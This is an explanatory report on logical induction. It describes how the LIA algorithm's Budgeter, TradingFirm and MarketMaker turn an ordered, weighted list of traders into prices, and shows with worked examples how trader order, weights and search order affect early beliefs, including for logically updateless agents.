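# How the Order and Weights of Traders Shape a Logical Inductor's Beliefs

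## What a logical inductor is and why its early beliefs matter

A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as proofs come in. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the concept and an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm runs a market in mathematical statements among all efficient trading programs, and its prices serve as the probabilities. The builder must first put the trading programs in some order and give each a starting weight. The main theorems hold for every order, but the prices on a given day depend on the order the builder picked.

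### Uncertainty about mathematics

A person who knows exactly which program a computer runs can still be unsure of its output. The input might depend on a coin toss she did not see. Or she might know everything about the set-up but not have done the calculation, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd. Garrabrant and colleagues call doubt about the coin empirical uncertainty and doubt about the digit logical uncertainty. She has to look at the coin to resolve the first, but she can resolve the second by calculation alone.

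Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well, but it can't represent uncertainty about the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose φ is true. Then φ is a theorem. Every statement implies every theorem, so "1+1=2" implies φ. Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2, even before calculating anything. The same is true of every other theorem, however long its proof.

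The statistician I. J. Good had seen the difficulty by 1950. Later writers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking, proposed relaxing the law until someone has proved the implication. Their proposal doesn't settle what probability φ should have in the meantime, and people do seem to have such probabilities. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, people were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, though nobody could work out how much more.

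A decision sometimes depends on the probability assigned to a statement before it is proved. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, discusses programs that read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. A program might search for a proof that the other will cooperate, but a search with a fixed limit either finds a proof or returns nothing. If the other program's code is unfamiliar, the program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and Levine suggests logical induction as one way to provide it.

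### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats the probability of a sentence on a given day as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price of φ on day 5 is 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares of φ that day at 75 cents each.

A deductive process settles the bets, as a race settles bets on horses. It is a program that releases more proved sentences each day. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and by day n the process has released every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof is a million characters long is not released until day one million. Prices are useful because they can be sensible long before the theorem is released.

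Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so the bookkeeping uses plausible worlds to value shares that have not paid out. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence without contradicting, by propositional logic, what the process has released so far. Propositional logic covers "and", "or", "not" and "if", but not facts about numbers. No plausible world makes both φ and "not φ" true, but a world in which the same digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 stays plausible until the process has released sentences that exclude it. The standard is deliberately low because a computer can check a finite list of sentences against it, which no one can do in general for full mathematical consistency.

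A trader is a program that each day outputs a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at each possible price. The rule must be continuous, and the program must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For example, a trader can order 0.9 − p shares of φ when the price is p dollars, so at 60 cents it buys 0.3 of a share. It can't use the rule "buy one share below 50 cents, otherwise sell one" because the order would jump at 50 cents.

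The market needs the ban on jumps because without it there may be no price at which a trader neither buys nor sells. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Its shares are then worth a dollar at any price below 50 cents and nothing at any other price. If a trader switches from buying to selling right at 50 cents, no price brings its orders to zero. Continuity guarantees that such a price exists somewhere between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells.

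### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose the market prices φ at 40 cents and "not φ" at 45. A trader can buy one share of each for 85 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is immediately worth $1, whether or not anyone ever proves φ. The trader gains 15 cents without risk.

To make this rule continuous, the trader buys a number of pairs equal to the amount by which the sum of the two prices falls short of 1. At the prices above, it buys 0.15 of a pair and gains 0.15 × 0.15 dollars, or 2.25 cents. If the market never corrects itself, the trader gains 2.25 cents every day.

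A trader exploits a market if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and all worlds plausible on each day. Net worth here means the value of the trader's cash and shares in a given world, and the lower bound can be negative. Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share daily. Until the process releases a proof, the trader is at a loss in some plausible worlds, but that loss is bounded. From then on, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day.

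A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits. This requirement is the logical induction criterion.

The logical induction criterion adapts an argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the laws of probability by showing that a person who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book. Their standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time because, as the philosopher Ellery Eells observed, the bookmaker wins as soon as he knows one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the standard in two ways. They require the bookmaker's strategy to run in polynomial time, and they do not count a one-off win against the reasoner.

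The second handicap matters a lot for what follows. This trader's total winnings are the sum of the squared daily shortfalls, and the criterion requires only that the sum be finite. If the market underprices the pair by 15 cents for 1,000 days and then prices it correctly forever, the trader finishes with $22.50 and has not exploited the market. The sum can be very large, and the trader can earn all of it at the start.

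### Guarantees in the limit

The central theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that a computer can meet the criterion, because for every deductive process there is a computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account by the same group, lists twelve properties one might want in a reasoner about mathematics. The group designed logical inductors for only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow.

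Several of the ten concern where prices end up. The price of each sentence converges to a single value, because otherwise a trader could profit from its swings. For example, if the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader that never held more than one share could buy below 40 cents and sell above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability. The price of every theorem converges to $1, and the price of every refutable sentence converges to $0. If two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. Coherence in the limit is not impressive by itself, because an algorithm could achieve it by waiting for proofs.

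A logical inductor can also learn a pattern before it can prove the individual cases. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no single proof covers all inputs. For each number n there is a sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". The sentence is quick to write down, and running the program will eventually prove it, perhaps after a million years. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, regardless of how slowly the program runs. A similar result holds for statistical patterns. If the sentences instead claim that digits of π at enormous positions are 7s, their prices approach 10 cents as the positions grow, provided that no efficient method can pick out positions where sevens are unusually common or rare.

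Here, "approaches" means that for any margin, such as one cent, there is a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is never off by more than that margin. The theorem puts no upper limit on N, so it could be day 40 or a day billions of years away.

A better proof could not fully solve this problem, because no computer program can take any theorem and any margin and return a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program would let us decide whether any given sentence has a proof. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a day after the program's predicted day on which the price is outside that margin. One search must succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But deciding provability is impossible for theories such as Peano arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge these limits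 and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### The criterion and the algorithm

The phrase "logical induction" can refer to two things. One is the criterion, a test that applies to an infinite sequence of prices. It is defined using the set of all traders, without any order among them. Many sequences pass, since changing the prices on finitely many days never affects the result. Similarly, the sequences 1/n and 1,000,000/n both tend to zero, even though their first hundred terms differ greatly.

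LIA, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, is one way to produce a sequence that passes. A computer cannot consult infinitely many traders in one day, so LIA needs them in a list. On day n it considers the first n traders, giving smaller weights to those further down. Garrabrant and colleagues make their list by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and going through the pairs in some computable order. The proof only requires that each efficient trader appear at least once.

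Two people could therefore run LIA on the same deductive process with different lists and see quite different prices on day 10. Both would still have a logical inductor, and the price of every theorem would eventually approach $1. This freedom is convenient for proving that logical inductors exist, since the proof doesn't require choosing the list carefully. In practice, though, Garrabrant and colleagues note that LIA's running time "depends heavily on the particular enumerations" used. They also concede in the shorter account that how their inductor updates its beliefs "is not very transparent", so it is hard to tell by inspection how a given list affects a given day's prices.

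### Why anyone would act on early prices

If early prices are this unreliable, someone who wants accuracy has no reason to use them instead of waiting for later ones. In a sense, a logical inductor's own probabilities come to reflect this. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, roughly and in the long run, its present probability for a sentence, conditional on the sentence's future price being above 95 cents, is at least 95%.

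The case for using early beliefs comes from decision theory. An agent is logically updateless if it chooses how to act from beliefs it held before it worked out certain mathematical facts, and sticks to that choice after it knows them. To see the appeal, suppose a reliable predictor offers an agent a deal about a digit of π that the agent has not yet calculated. If the digit is even, the predictor will ask the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor will pay the agent $300, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. If the agent thinks odd and even are equally likely, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100 = $100 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the agent settles on paying. It then calculates the digit and finds that it is even, and the predictor asks for the money.

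An agent that acts on its latest beliefs now refuses to pay, since paying can't make the digit odd. But a reliable predictor foresees the refusal, so this agent would not have received the $300 if the digit had been odd. The updateless agent pays. One objection is that an even digit could never have been odd, so the $300 was never available. The usual reply is that the agent could not have known this when it chose its policy, and that over a long series of deals about different digits, about half of them odd, the agents that pay end up with more money.

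The calculation depends only on q, the early probability of "odd". Paying is worth 300q − 100(1 − q) dollars, which is positive only when q is above one quarter. The agent therefore pays if q is 0.5 and refuses if q is 0.2, and it keeps to that choice after it learns the digit.

An agent that takes its beliefs from LIA must get q from the prices on a particular day, before the market has computed the digit. The limit theorems leave that day's price open, and it depends partly on the list of traders, which the market's builder could have written in almost any order. Later prices will correct a bad value of q, but a logically updateless agent will already have made its choice by then. The arbitrary order of the list may therefore affect such an agent permanently.

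## How the algorithm turns a list of traders into prices

LIA sets prices one day at a time, using three subroutines that Garrabrant and colleagues call Budgeter, TradingFirm, and MarketMaker. Budgeter limits how much each trader on the list can lose. TradingFirm combines the limited traders into one large trader, and MarketMaker finds prices at which that trader has almost nothing to gain. Most of the builder's arbitrary choices are made in TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

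### Listing the traders

Every trader must run in polynomial time, but no program can check in general whether another program does, so LIA gives each trader's program a time limit. Each entry on the list is a pair (M, f), where M is a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer program) and f is a polynomial. On day n, LIA runs M on the input n for at most f(n) steps. If M finishes in time and outputs a valid trading rule, the trader uses that rule for the day. Otherwise, the trader makes no trade.

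Suppose M needs n³ steps to write down its rule on day n. The entry that pairs M with the limit n² runs out of time on every day after the first, so it almost never trades. M also appears with the limits n³, n³ + 1, n⁴ and so on, and those entries all trade identically. An efficient trader therefore appears on the list many times, and its total influence is the sum of its influence at each position.

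A trader must output a formula rather than a number of shares, because LIA has to calculate what the trader would do at prices it has not set yet. The formula may combine today's prices, earlier prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, or taking 1/max(1, x). These operations are continuous, so every formula built from them is too.

Trader k makes no trades before day k, so LIA only has to consider the first n entries on day n. The delay doesn't affect the proof, since a trader that could make unlimited gains still can after missing its first k − 1 days. But it means that a good trader at place 1,000,000 has no effect on prices for 999,999 days. Many programs never output a valid trading rule, so a list that isn't carefully ordered might well begin with many entries that do nothing.

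### Limiting each trader's losses

MarketMaker sets prices based only on the combined gains of all the traders. If one trader lost a dollar each day while another gained a dollar, the total would be zero, and the market would never correct the prices the successful trader was exploiting. Budgeter prevents this by limiting how much each trader can lose.

It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. Let G(W) be the trader's net gain up to yesterday in a plausible world W, and let L(W) be what today's trade would lose in W. The trader then has b + G(W) dollars left in that world. Budgeter multiplies today's trade by

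min over plausible worlds W of 1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + G(W))).

If the trader can afford today's loss in every plausible world, the factor is 1 and the trade goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the factor shrinks the trade until the worst-case loss equals the trader's remaining money.

For example, suppose a trader with a budget of $1 is already down 60 cents in the worlds where φ is false. It now tries to buy two more shares of φ at 40 cents each. The purchase would lose 80 cents in those worlds, which is twice the 40 cents the trader has left there, so the algorithm halves the order to one share. In the worlds where φ is true, the purchase makes money, so those worlds impose no limit.

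Budgeter can also stop a trader altogether. Each day, it checks whether the original trader, with its trades at full size, would have been down by b dollars or more on any earlier day in some world that was plausible then. If so, the copy with budget b makes no further trades. In the example, the original trader would have bought both shares and would be down $1.40 where φ is false, so the copy with a budget of $1 stops permanently the next day.

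LIA makes a copy of every trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, because it can't compute in advance the most that a given trader will ever lose. If a trader would exploit the market while never losing as much as $7, its copy with a budget of $7 makes exactly the same trades and exploits the market as well.

### Adding the traders together

TradingFirm's trade on day n is the sum

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (day n's trade by the copy of trader k with budget b).

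The copies of trader 1 have weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. The weights of trader 2's copies add up to 1/4, and those of trader 10's copies add up to 1/1,024. All the weights together add up to 1.

There are infinitely many budgets, but LIA only needs a finite calculation. It can compute an upper limit on how many shares a trader could have traded by day n, and therefore on how much it could have lost. Every copy with a budget above that loss limit behaves exactly like the original, so LIA replaces those copies with one trade that has their combined weight.

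A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and TradingFirm scales that loss by 2^(−k−b). Summed over all budgets, the losses of trader k's copies can total at most 2 × 2^(−k) dollars. That is $1 for trader 1, 50 cents for trader 2 and about a fifth of a cent for trader 10. A trader's place on the list therefore sets the most it can lose, however large its orders are.

TradingFirm can lose at most $2 in total. If one copy made unlimited gains, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of them and lose at most $2 on everything else, so its gains would be unlimited too. So LIA only has to protect the market from TradingFirm to protect it from every trader.

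### Finding the prices

MarketMaker receives TradingFirm's combined formula and has to find prices at which the firm cannot gain. Garrabrant and colleagues show that such prices exist by using a rule that adjusts any list of prices. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. Results above 1 become 1, and results below 0 become 0. The rule adds shares to dollars, but the mismatch in units doesn't matter because the rule only needs to raise a price when the firm wants to buy and lower it when the firm wants to sell.

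This rule is continuous because the traders' formulas are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Here a point is a list of prices between 0 and 1, with one dimension for each sentence. At an unchanged point, the firm either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0. None of these can make a profit, whichever sentences are true.

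The theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate the prices, and the exact prices may be irrational, so MarketMaker approximates them. It goes through all finite lists of sentences and rational prices in a fixed order and returns the first one at which the firm's trade on day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars. This limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and less than a tenth of a cent on day 10. The daily limits add up to $1, so TradingFirm can never gain more than that and does not exploit the market. It follows that no efficient trader does either. The argument also limits how much any one copy can gain, depending on its weight.

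MarketMaker checks the gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences involved, even one that makes both φ and "not φ" true. It does not use what the deductive process has released. Proofs affect the market only through Budgeter, which uses plausible worlds, and through traders that compute what has been proved. After the process releases φ, a trader on the list therefore has to buy φ to push its price up to $1.

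The search can take an extremely long time. With five sentences and prices in steps of a tenth of a cent, there are about 10^15 lists to try. The search ends when it reaches a suitable list, so its length depends on the order in which it tries the lists and on the traders, which determine which lists are suitable. LIA's running time therefore depends heavily on how both the rational numbers and the traders are enumerated. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how fast a logical inductor runs and how fast its prices settle, but they leave measuring it to others.

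### What the builder is free to choose

The proof that LIA works depends on few details of these choices. For instance, every weight must be positive and TradingFirm's possible losses must be limited, but the weight doesn't have to halve from each trader to the next. Trader k could have the total weight 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 2^(−k). These weights also add up to 1, but trader 10 would have 1/110 instead of 1/1,024.

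| Choice | Version in the 2016 paper | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Order of traders | Any computable list of program and time-limit pairs | Every efficient trader appears somewhere |
| Weights | 2^(−k−b) | All positive, with a limit on the firm's total losses |
| Start days | Day k for trader k | Every trader starts eventually, only finitely many by any given day |
| Order of the price search | Any computable order | Every finite list of rational prices comes up |
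| Allowed gain per day | 2^(−n) on day n | Always positive, with a finite sum |

### A market with two traders

A small market shows how much these choices can matter. The example and its calculations are original to this report, not taken from the 2016 paper. The market has one sentence, φ, which the deductive process has neither proved nor refuted. Trader A demands 0.9 − p shares of φ when the price is p, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. Trader B demands 0.1 − p shares. The other traders on the list make no trades. Neither A nor B can lose more than about 20 cents in a day, so even the $1 budgets have no effect for the first few days.

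Suppose A is first on the list and B is second. From day 2 on, A's copies have a total weight of 1/2 and B's have 1/4, and the firm demands

½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.1 − p) = 0.475 − 0.75p

shares. This is zero at p = 0.633. If B is first, the same calculation gives p = 0.367. The builder has moved the balance price of an undecided sentence by 27 percentage points just by exchanging two entries.

With demands of this form, the balance price is the weighted average of the prices at which each trader neither buys nor sells. When A is first, its price of 0.9 counts twice as much as B's 0.1. In this respect, the weights resemble a prior probability distribution over forecasters.

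The weights and start days also affect the price. With A first and weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), A would have weight 1/2 and B 1/6, and the balance price would be 0.7. If trader k could not trade until day k², B would do nothing before day 4, and the balance price on days 2 and 3 would be 0.9.

A trader can partly make up for a low place by trading more. Suppose B is second but demands four times as many shares, 4(0.1 − p). The balance price on day 2 is 0.367, the same as if the original B had been first. But the larger trades use up more of B's budgets. At that price B sells about 1.07 shares, which would lose 68 cents if φ is true, so its copy with a budget of $1 has only 32 cents left for day 3.

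### How the search order decides early prices

MarketMaker only has to find a price at which the firm's gain is within the day's allowance, which is large in the first few days. The example so far has assumed that it finds the exact balance price.

If A is first on the list, only A trades on day 1. The firm would gain the most at a price of 0, where it would get 0.45 of a share for nothing and make 45 cents if φ is true. The allowance is 50 cents, so every price from 0 to 1 passes. The same holds if B is first. Any trader that can't make more than $1 on its first day can't rule out any price that day if it is at the top of the list, because its weight and the allowance are both one half.

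On day 2 the allowance is 25 cents. With A first, the firm buys when p is below 0.633 and gains (0.475 − 0.75p)(1 − p) dollars if φ is true. Above 0.633 it sells and gains (0.75p − 0.475)p dollars if φ is false. These gains stay within the allowance at every price between about 0.21 and about 0.975. With the same traders in the same order, a search that starts with 9/10 therefore sets the price of φ at 0.9, and one that starts with 1/4 sets it at 0.25.

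Suppose the search tries fractions in order of their denominators: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on. The prices for the first five days are then as follows.

| Day | Allowance | Prices that pass, A first | Prices that pass, B first | Price set, A first | Price set, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $0.25 | 0.211 to 0.975 | 0.025 to 0.789 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
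| 3 | $0.125 | 0.369 to 0.833 | 0.167 to 0.631 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | $0.0625 | 0.475 to 0.745 | 0.255 to 0.525 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | $0.03125 | 0.542 to 0.693 | 0.307 to 0.458 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The order of the traders doesn't affect the price for the first four days. On day 1 every price passes, so the price is 0, the first one the search tries. On days 2 to 4 a price of 1/2 passes whichever trader is first, and the search reaches it before any other price that passes. On day 5 the ranges of passing prices under the two orders no longer overlap, so the price depends on which trader is first.

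In this market the search order loses its influence as the allowance shrinks because there is only one balance price, but other markets have several. Suppose the only trader demands p − 0.5 shares, so it buys when the price is above 0.5 and sells when it is below. At a price of 0.5 it does nothing. At a price of 1 it buys half a share at $1 per share, the most a share can pay, so it can't make a profit. At a price of 0 it sells half a share for nothing, which can't make a profit either. All three prices pass on every day, however small the allowance. The price of φ will be 0 if the search tries 0 first and 1 if it tries 1 first. Other traders may remove some of these solutions, but Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that at least one exists.

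A comment on the AI Alignment Forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* describes something similar for a restricted class of traders. Fixing these traders' weights still leaves a set of suitable forecasters, namely the minimum points of a function that can have more than one minimum.

Early prices in a real run can contradict each other. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a simple implementation of LIA whose user supplies a trader with each new observation, and so chooses their order by hand. In its sample run, the price after the first update is 1 for "the sky is blue" and 0 for "the sky is blue or the sky is green", although the first sentence implies the second. After the second update, the two prices are swapped. A search that tries the simplest numbers first will often produce exact zeros and ones while the allowance is still large, which is probably what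 happened here.

### Sentences that nobody trades

MarketMaker gives a price above 0 only to sentences that appear in TradingFirm's trade, so if no active trader has an order for a sentence, its price that day is 0. This price doesn't reflect evidence against the sentence, and the sentence's negation can also have a price of 0 that day.

This happens in the two-trader market, where neither A nor B trades "not φ", so its price stays at 0 even when the price of φ is 0.633. The two prices should add up to 1, and a trader that buys φ and "not φ" together whenever their prices total less than 1 would push the total towards 1. But such a trader has no effect until its start day, and from then on it has only the weight set by its place on the list. If the first ten entries on the list don't trade, every sentence has a price of 0 on day 10, including "1+1=2".

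An agent that chooses a policy from the prices on such a day would treat these zeros as probabilities. In the deal about a digit of π, it would refuse to pay because the price of "odd" is 0, even though the price of "even" is also 0.

### Budgets that run out before the truth is known

The traders start with the weights 2^(−k−b). A trader loses part of its weight each time Budgeter stops one of its copies. It loses half of its starting weight when Budgeter stops the $1 copy, and three quarters in total once Budgeter has also stopped the $2 copy.

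Budgeter can stop a copy even if its trader is right. Suppose φ is true and a trader buys one share a day at 50 cents for 30 days before the process releases a proof of φ. Just before the proof, the trader had lost $15 in the plausible worlds where φ is false, so Budgeter had stopped all of its copies with budgets of up to $15. Those copies keep their shares and profit from them, but they never trade again. The trader has only 1/32,768 of its starting weight left for every later sentence. A trader that bought a single share of φ and then waited for the proof would have kept all of its weight.

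Budgets can also increase the advantage of being first. In the two-trader market with A first, suppose for simplicity that the price stays at 0.633 for 60 days. Each day A buys about 0.27 of a share, which costs it 17 cents if φ is false. B sells about 0.53 of a share, which costs it nearly 20 cents if φ is true. After 60 days A is down $10.13 in the worlds where φ is false, and B is down $11.73 in the worlds where φ is true. By then Budgeter has stopped A's copies with budgets of up to $10 and B's with budgets of up to $11.

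A's remaining weight is 1/2,048 and B's is 1/8,192. A started with twice B's weight and now has four times as much. The balance price has therefore risen from 0.633 to 0.74, even though the process has released nothing about φ. At the new price, A risks about 12 cents a day and B about 17, so A's lead grows faster than before. If B had been first, the balance price would have fallen from 0.367 to 0.26 over the same 60 days.

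## What holds for every list of traders and what does not

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the main theorems about logical inductors from the logical induction criterion alone, without referring to a list of traders. They usually suppose that a market lacks some property and describe an efficient trader that would then exploit the market. No efficient trader can exploit a market that satisfies the criterion, so the market must have the property. Every list used in LIA contains that trader, and the argument works wherever the trader appears.

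### Why prices settle

The proof that prices converge is an example. If the price of φ kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high each time. It couldn't suddenly switch to buying at 40 cents, though, because that would break the rule against jumps. It also couldn't buy a share on every cheap day, because it might meet 10 cheap days in a row, then 100, then 1,000. Such a trader would profit from each batch, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

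Garrabrant and colleagues fix both faults with a trader that never holds more than one share. At 40 cents or less, it buys enough to bring its holding to one share. Between 40 and 45 cents, it buys a fraction of that amount, and the fraction falls steadily to zero at 45. It doesn't trade between 45 and 55 cents. Between 55 and 60 cents it sells part of its holding, and at 60 cents or more it sells everything.

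Suppose the price is 43 cents, then 39, then 57, then 62. The trader buys 0.4 of a share at 43 cents and 0.6 at 39, then sells 0.4 at 57 and 0.6 at 62. It pays 40.6 cents in total and receives 60, a gain of 19.4 cents. Since it never buys above 45 cents or sells below 55, it makes at least 10 cents on each share it buys and sells. It is never down by more than 45 cents. Its order depends on its holding, which depends on all earlier prices, but it can still write the formula for day n in polynomial time.

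This trader has some place k on LIA's list. It never loses as much as a dollar, so its copy with a budget of $1 makes all of its trades, with weight 2^(−k−1). That weight is 1/4 if k is 1, and a decimal that starts with about 300,000 zeros if k is a million. With either weight, infinitely many swings would give both the copy and TradingFirm unlimited gains. MarketMaker prevents this, so the swings must end. The trader's place on the list can affect how many swings there are before they end.

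Other proofs use traders that contain a number nobody knows. Suppose the price of a theorem φ settled near 90 cents instead of $1. A trader could wait until some day s, by which the deductive process has released enough to prove φ and the price has settled. It could then buy one share of φ every day, making about 10 cents each time. Nobody has to work out s, because the list contains a separate trader for every possible value, and at least one of them waits long enough. The proof shows that the price approaches $1 but not when it gets close.

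### Changing the prices on finitely many days

If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even after someone ruins its beliefs on day 23 by setting the price of every sentence to 0.

To prove this, suppose a trader exploits the ruined market. The same trader might not exploit the original one, even though the prices match from day 24 on, because a trader's orders can depend on earlier prices. For example, if a trader buys p shares of φ every day, where p is the price of φ on day 23, then changing that price changes its order on every later day.

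The proof deals with this by constructing a modified copy of the trader. Wherever the trader's formula refers to a price from day 23 or earlier, the copy uses the ruined market's price as a constant. The copy therefore places the same orders in the original market as the trader places in the ruined one. The two pay different prices only on day 23. If the trader bought or sold at most one share that day, their net worths never differ by more than $1. So if the trader makes unlimited gains with limited losses in the ruined market, the copy does so in the original. The same argument works in the other direction.

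A logical inductor can price "1+1=2" at 0 on day 23 and at 99 cents on day 24. A reasoner who updates by Bayes' theorem could not make a similar change, because once they give a statement probability 0, no evidence can raise it.

Only finitely many days can be ruined. Suppose someone set the price of "1+1=2" to 0 on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever. A trader could order 1 − p shares on each of those days, where p is the price. It would get a free share each time, and each share would be worth a dollar once the process released a proof.

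It follows that any finite run of prices is the start of some logical inductor. For example, someone could choose any prices for the first million days and use LIA's prices from then on. Whatever early day the agent uses in the deal about a digit of π, some logical inductors price "odd" at 0.5 on that day, so the agent pays, and others price it at 0.2, so the agent refuses. The criterion is no basis for preferring either kind of inductor.

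LIA cannot produce every early price that the logical induction criterion allows. On day 1, for example, it can give a positive price only to sentences that the first trader on its list trades. Since the criterion rules out no early price, any reason to trust a particular one has to come from the algorithm and the list.

### Sentences that the axioms settle

A sentence is decidable if the axioms behind the deductive process prove or refute it, and undecidable otherwise. Any two logical inductors over the same axioms agree in the limit on every decidable sentence, because both prices go to $1 if the sentence is provable and to $0 if it is refutable. The list of traders therefore has an effect on the price of a decidable sentence that eventually fades.

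For some sequences of sentences, any two logical inductors come to agree on prices before the sentences are proved. Every logical inductor learns the pattern of the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. So the difference between two inductors' prices on day n for the sentence about input n approaches zero as n grows, even if settling the sentence by computation would take another million years. The same is true for sentences about sevens at enormous positions in π, if those digits look random to the traders in both markets, although one market's prices might get close to 10 cents much later than the other's.

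### Sentences that the axioms leave open

Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute the sentence that expresses its own consistency. A logical inductor's price for an undecidable sentence like this still converges, but two inductors can converge to different values.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of an undecidable sentence is never 0 or 1, a property they call non-dogmatism. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence φ went to 0. A trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but its number of shares would grow without bound. Since the axioms don't refute φ, there are always plausible worlds in which every share is worth a dollar. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so the price can't go to 0. A similar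 trader that sells shares keeps the limit below 1.

The property extends to infinite sets of axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if ZFC is consistent with the axioms the inductor already has, the limiting price of "the first n axioms of ZFC all hold" stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. A reasoner who treated each axiom as an independent coin toss would give probability zero to all of them holding.

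They also prove a more exact lower limit for single sentences, which they call an Occam bound. Let κ(φ) be the prefix complexity of φ, roughly the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. For each logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that the limiting price of every sentence φ that the axioms don't refute is at least

C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

If the axioms don't prove φ, the limiting price is also at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)). The bounds are therefore further from 0 and 1 for simple sentences than for complicated ones. For a sentence with a complexity of 50 bits, the lower bound is C times about 10^(−15).

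The proof uses a trader for each whole number m. Trader m buys up to m + 1 shares of any sentence whose price is below 2^(−κ)/(m + 1). It can't compute κ exactly, so it uses estimates that improve over time and never make it overspend. It spends at most 2^(−κ) dollars on each sentence. These amounts add up to at most $1, so the trader never risks more than that. If the axioms don't refute φ but its limiting price is below 2^(−κ)/(2m + 2), trader m ends up with all m + 1 shares of φ, and in some plausible worlds it is ahead by at least m dollars.

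If there were such a sentence for every m, one trader could combine half of trader 2, a quarter of trader 8, an eighth of trader 24 and so on. These parts would gain at least $1, $2, $3 and so on in some plausible worlds, while the total risk stayed below $1, so the combined trader would exploit the market. Therefore there is no such sentence for at least one m, and C can be 1/(2m + 2) for that m.

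C is the same for all sentences in one inductor but can differ between inductors. In LIA, a trader further down the list has a smaller weight and can gain more before MarketMaker's limit stops it. The proof therefore gives a smaller C if the list puts the combined trader later. C also depends on which universal computer defines κ. Switching computers changes every κ by at most a fixed number of bits. If that number is 20, C may have to change by a factor of about a million.

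### Choosing the limit in advance

A builder can pick the limiting price of an undecidable sentence. Trader A from the two-trader market demands 0.9 − p shares of φ when the price is p. Suppose we add a trader like this to LIA with a weight of 1 and a budget of $28, which is far more than the list gives any trader. Even the first trader's copies can lose only $1 in total.

On a day when the price is p, the added trader gains (0.9 − p)(1 − p) dollars if φ is true and −(0.9 − p)p dollars if φ is false. If we average the two, counting "true" nine times as heavily as "false", we get

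0.9(0.9 − p)(1 − p) − 0.1(0.9 − p)p = (0.9 − p)².

The average is never negative, and it is positive whenever the price isn't 0.9.

MarketMaker limits the traders' combined gain to $1. The listed traders can together lose at most $2, so the added trader can be ahead by at most $3 in any plausible world. As long as the process hasn't settled φ, this limit holds both in worlds where φ is true and in worlds where it is false. The sum of (0.9 − p)² over all days so far is therefore at most 3. Each day the price is at least 0.1 away from 0.9 adds at least 0.01, so there can be at most 300 such days. If φ is undecidable, the price converges to exactly 0.9.

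The added trader's budget never restricts its trades before φ is settled. Its gain where φ is true is at most $3, and the weighted average isn't negative, so its loss where φ is false is at most $27. If the process later proves or refutes φ, the budget limits the trader's losses to $28. All traders together can then lose at most $30, so the proof that LIA produces a logical inductor still works, and the price of φ goes to $1 if φ is proved or $0 if it is refuted.

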